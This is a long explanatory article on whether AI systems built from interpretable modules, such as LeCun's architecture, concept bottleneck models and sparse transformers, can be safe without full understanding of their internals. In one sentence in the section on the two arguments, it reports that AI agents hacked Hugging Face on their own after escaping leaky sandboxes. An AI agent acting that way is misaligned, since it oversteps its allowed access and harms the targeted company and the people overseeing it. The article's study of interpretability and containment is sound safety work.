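# Can an AI built from interpretable modules be safe if its internals are not fully understood?

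## The question and the kind of system it concerns

Some AI systems consist of separate modules, each with its own job and a defined input and output. One module might turn camera images into a list of objects, and another might use that list to choose an action. A module is interpretable by construction if its designers build it so that people can read what it computes without having to analyse it after training. A system built this way is easier to inspect than most of today's AI, but it is rarely readable throughout. Some modules learn their contents from data, and modules that make sense individually can still behave in unexpected ways together.

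People who work on AI safety disagree about whether an AI built from interpretable modules can be safe while part of its internals remains unknown. A system's internals are everything between its inputs and its actions: its code, its learned contents and the interactions between its modules. A system is opaque if nobody understands its internals well enough to predict its behaviour from them.

### Why most current AI is opaque

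Programmers write ordinary software instruction by instruction. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of a food delivery app that lets its user tip the driver because a person programmed it to. If the app malfunctions, an engineer can step through the code and see which line ran, as Anthropic's Josh Batson explained to Lawfare. There is a line responsible for the fault, though finding it in a big program may take weeks.

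Developers make modern AI models differently, through a process described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. They start with a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight. The developers feed the network examples, and whenever its output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does a little better. After a very large number of examples, the weights produce useful outputs. In a network that processes images, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects. Programmers don't write the edge detectors, which develop as the algorithm adjusts the weights.

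Developers know exactly how they train a model but very little about what the training produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." They use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

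Opacity comes in degrees. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have tools for identifying some of the concepts and computations in a trained network, and some leading developers now use these tools to supplement their safety tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes this use but says it is unclear how much the tools add beyond what other methods could provide. Engineers still have no way to find out why a large model gave a particular answer that is as good as stepping through the code of an ordinary program.

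### A modular design, step by step

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is a well-known proposal for a modular system, published when Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. He wanted machines that can plan and that learn as efficiently as people do (an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice). Interpretability was not his main aim, but the design gives every part a name and a function, which makes it a useful example here.

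LeCun's proposed architecture has six modules. The configurator sets up the others for the task at hand. The perception module takes signals from the sensors and estimates the current state of the world, or at least the part that matters for the task. The world model fills in what perception has missed and predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions. The cost module turns each state, present or predicted, into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as a level of discomfort. The actor plans by searching for actions with a low predicted cost. The short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.

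The cost module in LeCun's design has two parts. The first, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists damage to the machine and violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour among the things the intrinsic cost could penalise. The second part, the critic, is learned and estimates future intrinsic cost.

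One round of operation goes as follows. Perception produces an estimate of the present state. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would result, and the cost module scores them. The actor then changes the sequence to bring the score down, and keeps changing it until it finds no better one. It sends only the first action, or the first few, to the motors. Then the round starts again with fresh sensor data. If one leaves out uncertainty, the calculation is

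$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_0=\mathrm{Enc}(x), \qquad s_{t+1}=\mathrm{Pred}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $x$ is the sensor reading, $\mathrm{Enc}$ the perception module, $\mathrm{Pred}$ the world model, $C$ the cost, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state at that step. The sensor reading appears in it once, at the start. Everything afterwards, including the cost, works on the estimate $s_0$ and on predictions made from it.

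Control engineers have used this scheme for decades under the name model-predictive control. The key difference, according to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), is that the world model here is learned, whereas engineers traditionally wrote down the equations.

LeCun's later lectures put more weight on safety. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) divides the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the system is from its goal, and a guardrail objective, whose fixed terms are meant to ensure safety. The guardrail terms apply to every predicted state, so a plan that ends well but causes harm along the way scores badly. To account for uncertainty, the world model can predict several possible futures for the same actions, and the planner can prepare for the average one or the worst. LeCun wants systems to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning",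 though critics doubt that anyone can write adequate guardrail terms for a very capable system.

According to the forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a deep neural network. An engineer could therefore read the fixed part of the goal and follow the search for a plan, but the estimates and predictions used in that search would be long strings of learned numbers. The post predicts that researchers could learn to decode those numbers and would then see what the system was about to do. One reply to the post calls this extraordinarily hard, though still easier than with other designs. The modules can also pass corrections back to one another, so developers could adjust all the parts together for the final result, which is called end-to-end training. Parts trained this way may not keep the jobs their names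 suggest. LeCun's paper does not say outright that he would train the system this way.

LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to build world models of this kind (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026; Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). Tech Times also reports that research from his circle, released in late May 2026, showed that the current models are brittle.

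### A robot in a corridor

A hypothetical robot that carries parcels around an office building is a much simpler machine, but it is enough to show what the dispute is about. Its owners let it push light objects aside so that empty cartons don't hold it up. One evening, it comes across something lying on the floor of a corridor.

| Module | Job | What it passes on | Learned or hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
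| Perception | Turns camera and depth images into statements about objects | A list with a label, position, size and estimated weight for each object | Learned |
| World model | Stores the list alongside a floor map and predicts what each action would lead to | Predicted positions, contacts and delays | Hand-written rules, applied to entries that come from perception |
| Cost | Scores each predicted outcome for lost time, damage and contact with people | One number per outcome | Hand-written |
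| Planner | Compares waiting, driving round and pushing, and picks the action with the lowest score | One action | Hand-written |
| Motor control | Carries out the action | Wheel movements | Hand-written |

The interface between two modules is the data that one passes to the other. This robot's interfaces use plain words and numbers, which makes its design much more readable than LeCun's. An engineer reading the log might find an entry for a cardboard box two metres ahead, weighing half a kilogram. She could follow how the world model used that entry and why the planner chose one action over another, but not how the perception network got from several million pixels to the word "box".

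She also cannot tell from the log whether the thing on the floor is a box, a coat, a bag of tools or a person who has fainted. Grounding is the match between a symbol in the system and the thing in the world it is supposed to stand for. A perceptual error is a false output of the perception module, such as a wrong label or a missed object. A single wrong entry can change which action gets the lowest score.

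### The two arguments

Both arguments are reconstructions, and neither is any one author's wording.

The case for safety without full understanding starts from a system's reach, which is how much harm its available actions could do. Builders can restrict reach without knowing everything the modules learned in training. For example, they can add a safety envelope, which is a fixed limit on actions that a simple part enforces and the planner cannot override. A partly opaque system may then still have an acceptably low chance of doing serious harm.

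The argument from perceptual error starts from the fact that a planner has access to the world only through its world model. A single mistake in perception can make that model wrong, and a planner that runs exactly as its programmers intended will then choose the best action according to the wrong model. That action may be one nobody expected, and reading the planner's code would not have warned anyone, because the mistake came from perception, which is learned.

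The difference between a safety envelope and LeCun's guardrail terms matters to both arguments. The guardrail terms are part of the score, which depends on predicted states, so a false picture of the world can make them wrong along with the rest of the score. A safety envelope such as a cap on the robot's motor force works the same whatever the perception module outputs. The basic robot in the table has no such cap.

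LeCun puts great weight on containment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, and LeCun blamed poor oversight and system design. He said that the agents belonged in sandboxes but the sandboxes were leaky, and that such incidents are "totally preventable", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. His remark resembles the case for safety without full understanding, but it concerns another company's agents and is not evidence of how a system he designed would behave.

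### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating whether people can read a system's modules as if it settled whether the system is safe. Readability has to be judged for each module separately. In the delivery robot, people can read the planner and cost modules but not the perception module. The world model falls in between, because its rules are readable but its entries are only as good as the network that supplies them.

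Understanding the whole robot means being able to predict what it would do in a corridor it had never seen. Its behavior there depends on how the modules affect one another and on what the building contains. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* draws a comparison with self-driving cars. It argues that engineers can understand and debug a car's components separately, but that the interactions between components, across a wide range of surroundings, still require large and continuing spending on tests and redundancy.

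A system is safe if it has an acceptably low chance of causing serious harm in the conditions where it is used. The safety of the whole system therefore depends on where it works and what it can do there. The same robot with the same software might be safe in a warehouse that is empty at night and unsafe on a hospital ward. Safety also depends on more than how well people understand the system. A chainsaw is dangerous even though people understand how it works, and a toy car that weighs as much as an apple can do very little damage even if an opaque network steers it.

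A system can also be safe without being known to be safe. The robot might go ten years without hurting anybody even though its makers had no good grounds to expect that at the outset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose AI, meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict the risk in real use. A builder who cannot read the internals has to rely on such tests, or on limits that hold whatever the internals do.

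Several groups debate this question, and they do not always read one another's work. On alignment forums, where people discuss how to make advanced AI do what its makers intend, some contributors hope to write the algorithms of intelligence by hand, so that only the learned world model stays unknown. Others answer that a world model large enough to be useful would be unreadable anyway. These writers mostly have very capable future systems in mind. LeCun and others who propose architectures tend to treat safety as one property of a good design, alongside memory and planning. Safety engineers start from a particular machine in a particular setting and ask what happens when a component fails. AMI Labs promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails" and names industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses. Safety engineers were working in all three fields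 long before anyone proposed a learned world model.

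## What "interpretable by construction" means

Interpretability by construction comes from choices that designers make before training. Researchers can also make parts of an ordinary network readable by analysing it after training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced how ordinary language models make verbs agree with their subjects, and found that a set of about a hundred neurons was enough to control the behaviour. But researchers had to search for those neurons because nobody had designed them to be readable, and the next behaviour may be harder to trace. In the delivery robot, by contrast, anyone can read the entry "cardboard box, 0.5 kg" from the first day.

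### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties, often without defining the word. It distinguished three senses in which people can understand how a model works.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words, as when a step in a medical decision tree reads "blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure instead of the finished model. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, training provably reaches a unique solution. Lipton noted that deep learning offers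 no such guarantee.

A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. Someone may understand each rule in a list of 50,000, but nobody can hold them all in mind at once. Lipton argued that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a part with a clear meaning can be misread. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. Someone who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccination causes flu.

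Researchers still sort models this way, but they don't always use the terms in the same sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines "algorithmic transparency" as being able to inspect the calculation from input to output, whether or not anyone understands the training.

People who describe an AI as built from interpretable modules usually mean that it is decomposable down to some level. In the delivery robot, that level is the object list. Below it is the perception network, whose parts have no meanings that anyone has written down. Four kinds of design are meant to make systems decomposable to a lower level, or to build more of the system from interpretable parts.

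### Plain code written by language models

In 2024 Segerie and Gédéon, of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed a method they call constructability. A language model writes an AI system as an ordinary program and improves it through pull requests, which are proposed changes that reviewers can inspect, test and reject. The project's history then shows which change introduced a given behaviour. Where plain code can't do the job, small neural networks fill the gap, each trained for one narrow purpose. (Cognitive emulation, a related proposal, also relies on composing separate parts, but its proponents are more interested in building a powerful language model.)

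Segerie and Gédéon's best precedent is the chess program Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020. Over ten versions, its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 2748 to 3528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. This is good evidence that plain code can become superhuman without becoming enormous, but weaker evidence about perception, since a chess program receives the exact position of every piece. Segerie and Gédéon concede that people have not managed to classify photographs well without deep learning, and they consider it an open question whether AIs writing the code could.

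The researchers built a detector that decides whether a photograph belongs to a category consisting mostly of daisies. They began with an ontology, a chart of which parts make up which wholes. A flower has a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head has petals and a central disk. A segmentation program cut photographs into pieces, which the researchers sorted by hand because the AI models they tried were too unreliable. They trained a small network to recognise each part, using isolated pieces on a black background. A further network with 25 parameters combined the petal and disk detectors into a flower-head detector.

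The flower-head detector was right 85% of the time, and the leaf and stem detectors about 90%. The complete system reached 76% on a set of images that was half flowers and half other things, where guessing would get 50%. An ordinary network with 1,000 parameters reached 92%, so the readable system made three times as many mistakes. The exact figures are a little uncertain. Early readers quoted 79% from the post, and the post gives the size limit for each small network as 1,000 parameters in one place and 1,000 neurons in another, which can mean a much larger network.

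The design did make faults easier to locate. On one photograph, the researchers could see that the petal detector was working and the disk detector was wrong, so they knew which to repair. They also replaced the petal detector with another, trained from a different random start on slightly different data, and accuracy did not noticeably drop. The original was evidently detecting petals, whereas a module trained end to end might not do the job it is named for.

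A reader of this system can follow the ontology and the output of each detector. The 960 learned numbers inside the leaf detector have no labels, and their main advantage is that there are few of them. A much more capable system would be far too large for a person to simulate, even if each function were clear. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts, or 100 million lines of code at ten lines per concept. They expect to need AI help to review that much code.

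### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model reaches its answer in two stages. A network first scores the input on a list of named concepts, such as "brown wing" or "curved beak". A much simpler predictor, often a weighted sum, then turns those scores into an answer, such as the species of a bird. In the notation of Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, slightly simplified,

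$$\hat y = f(\hat c), \qquad \hat c = h(g(x))$$

where $x$ is the image, $g$ extracts features from it, $h$ turns the features into concept scores $\hat c$, and $f$ produces the answer $\hat y$. People can read the names of the concepts and, if $f$ is simple, how much each one counts. They should also be able to correct a wrong score and watch the answer change. They can't read $g$ and $h$, which are typically complex networks.

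All of this depends on each score measuring the concept it is labeled with. Scores often carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. The 2024 paper *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* distinguishes hard models, which pass on a yes or no for each concept, from soft models, which pass on a probability.

Suppose a soft model gives "brown wing" a score of 0.91 for a photograph of a sparrow and 0.87 for a wren. A reader takes both as "yes". If developers train the two stages together, the training algorithm adjusts both the concept scores and the final predictor to identify more species correctly. The small difference between the scores helps distinguish sparrows from wrens, so training preserves or widens it, and the final predictor comes to treat 0.91 as a sign of a sparrow. Across a hundred such scores, the decimals can carry a lot of extra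 information. A reader who sees a "yes" for "brown wing" believes that the wing determined the prediction, when the information that did so may have come from the beak or the background. Training the stages one after the other doesn't rule out this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts that researchers found it first in jointly trained models and later in sequentially trained ones.

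Alshami and colleagues measure the leakage of a single concept as

$$L_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the true value of the concept, $\hat c_i$ is the model's score for it and $y$ is the correct answer. $I$ is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. The result is zero if the score reveals no more about the answer than the true value would.

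Their results on PartImageNet, a set of photographs in 158 classes, show how large the effect can be. The images have labels for only 40 concepts, too few to tell the classes apart, so a predictor trained on the true concept labels names the right class only about 12% of the time. Hard models reached 9% to 10%, as expected. Soft models reached 71% to 75%, close to an ordinary network's 77%. Some of the extra information may be harmless, such as how clearly a part shows in the picture, but the labels don't record that either. All these models got 98% or 99% of the concepts right, so a developer who checked only the concept labels would have found nothing wrong.

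*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make a model perform worse. Leakage also undermines corrections. When a person corrects a wrong "brown wing" score, the new value has only the intended meaning, but the final predictor has learned to use scores that carry extra information. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), such corrections can lower accuracy.

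Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard models, which round every concept score to yes or no. But a concept score can still be correct for the wrong reason. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined the standard test for concept bottleneck models, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The usual training labels give every photograph of a species the same concepts, including wing colour, even if the wing is out of sight. A network can therefore recognise the species from the bird's head and predict the wing colour from the species.

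To see whether this happens, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the image, so that they could trace the score to that patch. With the usual labels, the patch lay near the correct body part 80% of the time for concepts about the head but only 18% for concepts about the body. With labels made separately for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. Rounding the scores didn't remove the species information. A simple predictor identified the species 73% of the time from a standard image network's rounded scores, compared with 37.5% for the best predictor given the true concepts for each photograph. This is compatible with the finding that hard models don't leak, because a score that reveals the species doesn't count as leaking if the labels reveal it too.

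Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part a concept referred to. In one popular soft design, this changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone watching the scores would have missed most of the effect.

Some designs leak less than others. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in an existing design and no sign of it in the design it proposes. The delivery robot also has some protection, because its planner is hand-written and treats 0.5 kg as half a kilogram, so training cannot turn the decimals into a code that the planner uses. But the perception network could still label an object a cardboard box because it lies outside a storeroom.

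### Networks with very few connections

A neuron in an ordinary language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt to prevent this by removing most of the connections. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

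For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance on that task. The part that remained is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. Another circuit, which counts nested brackets, averages over all the preceding text. Knowing this let the researchers predict a fault, which a readable label alone would not have allowed. They reasoned that a long list would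 dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the complete model did fail on long lists.

The three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand were favourable cases, chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

The circuits may also describe the models incorrectly. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a forum post by a researcher on Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports a repeat of the experiment in which the sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits. But the same pruning method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time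 when two people in a sentence had the same gender, while many of the pruned circuits almost always chose the wrong one because they used a shortcut that the full model didn't. The post attributes these problems to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by looking at one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. By their strictest measure, the rule held up for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and about 10% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights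 in each sparse model had no short rule that passed. Some of those weights have very little effect on the model, and others may need a longer description.

### Symbolic world models

*Research Agenda*, a forum post from September 2025, sets out a more ambitious plan to produce a powerful world model with no planner or goals, written in a symbolic language that people can read.

The argument starts from how people understand complicated things. They break a body into organs, organs into tissues and tissues into cells, and each step is fairly simple once they have grasped the ones before. The author infers that the world itself has this layered structure. A layered description is also the shortest complete one, because it records shared features only once. So a good enough compression process should find the layers in a large and varied body of data. If the process has to minimise the length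 of a description in a language such as Python, the result should also be readable. A large neural network would make the description long, because every weight would add to its length.

The process that finds the description does not have to be readable and might use neural networks. In Lipton's terms, the plan is to give up algorithmic transparency and aim for decomposability. Even then, the author compares reading the description to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

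One weakness is that short code can be hard to read. Programmers who compete to write the shortest possible program often produce nearly illegible code. The author expects some of this but thinks practical adjustments could deal with it. A commenter objected that the plan needs a major breakthrough in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that fit data. Another doubted that a system could build a good world model without having goals, because there are endless facts to learn and only goals make some of them worth learning. The author replied that people could direct the learning by choosing data about a particular subject.

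The author identifies three technical problems. One has a well-developed theory, one has no formal statement yet, and the third has only preliminary ideas. No finished world model exists, so the claim that it would be readable is still a prediction.

### What readable designs cost in performance

For concept bottlenecks, the cost varies enormously between tests. Alshami and colleagues compared six designs with an ordinary network on three sets of images:

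| Images | Ordinary network | Soft bottlenecks | Hard bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |
| Objects with few labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |

Saralajew and colleagues give reason to doubt that a bird classifier can be made readable without losing accuracy. Much of the accuracy of readable classifiers comes from clues about the species that have nothing to do with the named concepts. When the researchers closed the routes they had identified for such clues, a simple predictor could name the species from the concept scores only 43% of the time. The accuracy of the concept scores also fell from 96% to 90%.

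A poor list of concepts explains part of the lost accuracy. Nobody could reliably identify 158 classes from the 40 concepts in PartImageNet, and a longer list might help. But hard models still lost between 19 and 37 percentage points on Pascal-Part, which has four concepts for every class. Alshami and colleagues note that hard models are also difficult to train. Some researchers would rather keep part of the leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing everything through the bottleneck can badly hurt performance. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage may be harmless when the concept list is incomplete, provided that developers know where the extra accuracy comes from.

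The main drawback of weight-sparse networks is the computing power they need. Gao and colleagues estimated that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability, and thought them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described the extra computation as substantial and said it remained difficult to keep a sparse model readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

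Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) are more hopeful in *Sparse Transformer*. They kept the connections but let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each of the model's main processing layers be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons in those layers to match the ordinary model's text prediction. Within the range they tested, making the layers about 2.3 times wider could offset a cut from 64 active neurons to 8, and they suggest that this would be practical for large models. Their model has five layers and learned from short children's stories, so the suggestion extrapolates far beyond what they tested.

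*Research Agenda* expects a readable language to lengthen the world model by only a fixed amount, however large the model grows. It argues that a program in one general-purpose language can run in any other with the help of an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the program. This argument doesn't limit the work of finding the readable version, which nobody yet knows how to do.

If methods for analyzing trained models improve, these drawbacks would become harder to justify, because such methods work on ordinary models without extra training. If the delivery robot's makers replaced its perception network with a hard concept bottleneck, they could see more of what led to a mistake. But hard bottlenecks made more mistakes on two of the three image sets above, so the robot might also misperceive its surroundings more often.

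## What can remain unknown when every part is readable

Suppose the delivery robot's makers accept that tradeoff, write as much of its software as they can in plain code, and give its learned parts a vocabulary of named concepts. An engineer can then read and follow any module, but she may still not know what a learned entry in that vocabulary actually responds to, or what the modules will do together.

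### Readable code with unreadable contents

In the forum post *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, Mayer (2024) proposed designing the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of producing them through training. The algorithms would stay fixed and only the world model would change. Mayer expected this to make the system easier to reason about.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, posed a dilemma in a reply to Mayer's post. If programmers have to type in facts such as "tires are black", the project is hopelessly impractical. If they don't, a learning algorithm has to extract such facts from unlabelled data, and it will produce a giant data structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The designers would then have to define the system's goals in terms of these entities without knowing what they stand for or how they will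 carry over to new situations.

Byrnes also pointed out that machine learning already has the division Mayer wanted. A typical system has a store of information, a learning algorithm that updates the store and an inference algorithm that consults it. In a language model, these are the weights, the training procedure that adjusts them and the calculation that runs from input to output. People write both algorithms, and the definition of what the store can hold, in legible code. Engineers fully understand both algorithms, and the only inscrutable part is what the store contains after training.

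A designer who promises readable learning and planning code has therefore not promised much, because developers of large language models have that already. What matters is how much of the system's knowledge sits in the store, and whether anyone can read it there. (The same objection came up in a 2026 forum exchange about brain-like world models.)

Mayer agreed that a world model would by default be too large to read, even if its smallest parts had clear labels. But he thought that someone who understood the algorithm would know what form the knowledge took, and that general rules could make that form easier to read. He compared this to programming, where avoiding "goto", an instruction that jumps to another place in the code, makes a program easier to follow whatever it does.

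### Following a calculation and grounding its symbols

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that labels solve less of this problem than people think. He gave the example of a small causal model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Anyone can read this model, but its calculations don't depend on the labels. Replacing "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings would leave every output the same. With different labels, the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise vary with the season and affect a person's sleep.

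A programmer can name a variable "sprinkler" without ensuring that it tracks real sprinklers. Wentworth held that interpretability is precisely about this connection between a model's internals and the outside world, and that logical and probabilistic models are no better than neural networks at providing it. Checking that a node labelled "tree" reliably represents trees is as hard as checking that a neuron does. He thought it somewhat lucky that neural networks succeeded, because their lack of labels at least makes people's ignorance obvious.

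One reply pointed out that "interpretable" had two meanings. The first is that people can follow how a model's parts produce its output, and a decision tree is far better than a neural network in that respect. The second is grounding, meaning that the model's labels match the things they are applied to, and there the two may be much closer. The delivery robot's decision to push a "cardboard box" is just as easy to trace when the object is really a person.

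Grounding is easier to establish in some designs than in others. The value of "season" can come from a calendar, and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, which anyone who doubts the value can inspect. A label that a network assigns to millions of pixels has no such simple source.

Another participant defended hand-written detectors even when they work badly. A program that finds trees by looking for green pixels will fail in a deciduous forest in winter, but anyone who reads the program can predict this. Wentworth answered that he would not call such a program interpretable as a tree detector, because it doesn't track trees. The participant replied that every system is meant for a range of conditions, and a detector that works only in daylight can still be usable. The participant's view seems more useful for safety, because people who know when a label will be wrong can keep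 the system out of those conditions or add another sensor.

Wentworth conceded that hand-written programs have grounding problems too. Their variables drift from what they are supposed to represent, and many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He thought the problem was much worse in a learned system of the same size. The bird classifiers, in which a score for wing colour depended on the bird's head, are a measured example of this problem in learned systems.

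Attempts to verify a label can also go wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper reviews evidence that several popular methods for explaining neural networks can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. If the robot's makers found a neuron that seemed to detect people, they would need to know how often their method finds such neurons by chance.

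### How much a known structure helps

A model with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to understand than one with 5,000. The disagreement is about large systems. Byrnes accepted that a readable design might do a language model's job with a billion unlabelled parameters instead of a trillion, but he considered both inscrutable. He also compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to a 5-million-line Python program with a million meaningless variable names. He thought the program would be somewhat easier to understand, but he didn't think the difference was huge.

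Mayer offered arithmetic as a counterexample. A neural network can learn to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, using a roundabout method involving waves. The obvious Python program for the same task is far easier to read. Byrnes replied that this program has no unlabelled parameters, and that no AI could do a real-world job without them.

Some large models have labels throughout. A researcher in probabilistic programming, which expresses models with uncertainty as programs, gave three examples in the discussion of Wentworth's claim: a game engine that simulates physical objects, the renderer behind Pixar's films, and a simulator of how epidemics spread. Each is too complicated for one person to understand completely, but people can read any part of it. Human programmers wrote all three, though, and the researcher admitted that automatic methods for writing such programs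 were at an early stage. The examples show that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable, but they leave open whether a learned model of similar size would be readable.

Knowing a system's inference procedure also helps when its stored knowledge is unreadable. If researchers discovered that a neural network was doing standard probability calculations on a large Bayes net, a graph of variables with probabilities linking them, they would consider it enormous progress, even if most of the variables remained mysterious. A designer who starts with a Bayes net already knows the procedure. It combines local pieces of information in a fixed way, so the system has less room for dangerous computations than an unrestricted network, and reviewers have less to inspect.

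Mayer wanted to go further and use the known structure to limit the system. If designers knew how the system stored concepts, they could work out the smallest set needed for a task and withhold the rest from the planner. A system designing a machine part would then be unable to plan how to manipulate people, even if its world model contained that knowledge. Designers could also limit how many steps ahead the planner searches.

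Byrnes doubted that either limit would hold in a very capable system. An algorithm that can look at a street and learn that there are cars will also learn that there are people. Someone trying to invent a better solar cell benefits from persuading others to fund more experiments, so a good enough planner would find knowledge about people useful. Nobody knows the search depth at which dangerous plans become possible, and a dangerous plan may be shorter than the intended one. He added that the difference between advising a person and manipulating one has very little to do with the format in which a system stores its knowledge.

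These objections are much weaker for the delivery robot. Its planner chooses among three actions, and its makers can list every fact the planner needs. The makers could remove the option of pushing anything over a certain size without knowing how the perception network works.

### Single neurons are more readable than researchers thought

All sides in these exchanges assumed that learned contents are very hard to label. In late 2026, several groups reported that individual neurons in language models are easier to label than researchers had believed.

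Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Cammarata argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the standard examples, including one that Cammarata had helped to find.

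In an essay, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as two half-neurons. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggested that about 90% of these half-neurons had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. Between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. Many odd combinations of jobs made sense once Cammarata looked at how a neuron had developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. The percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

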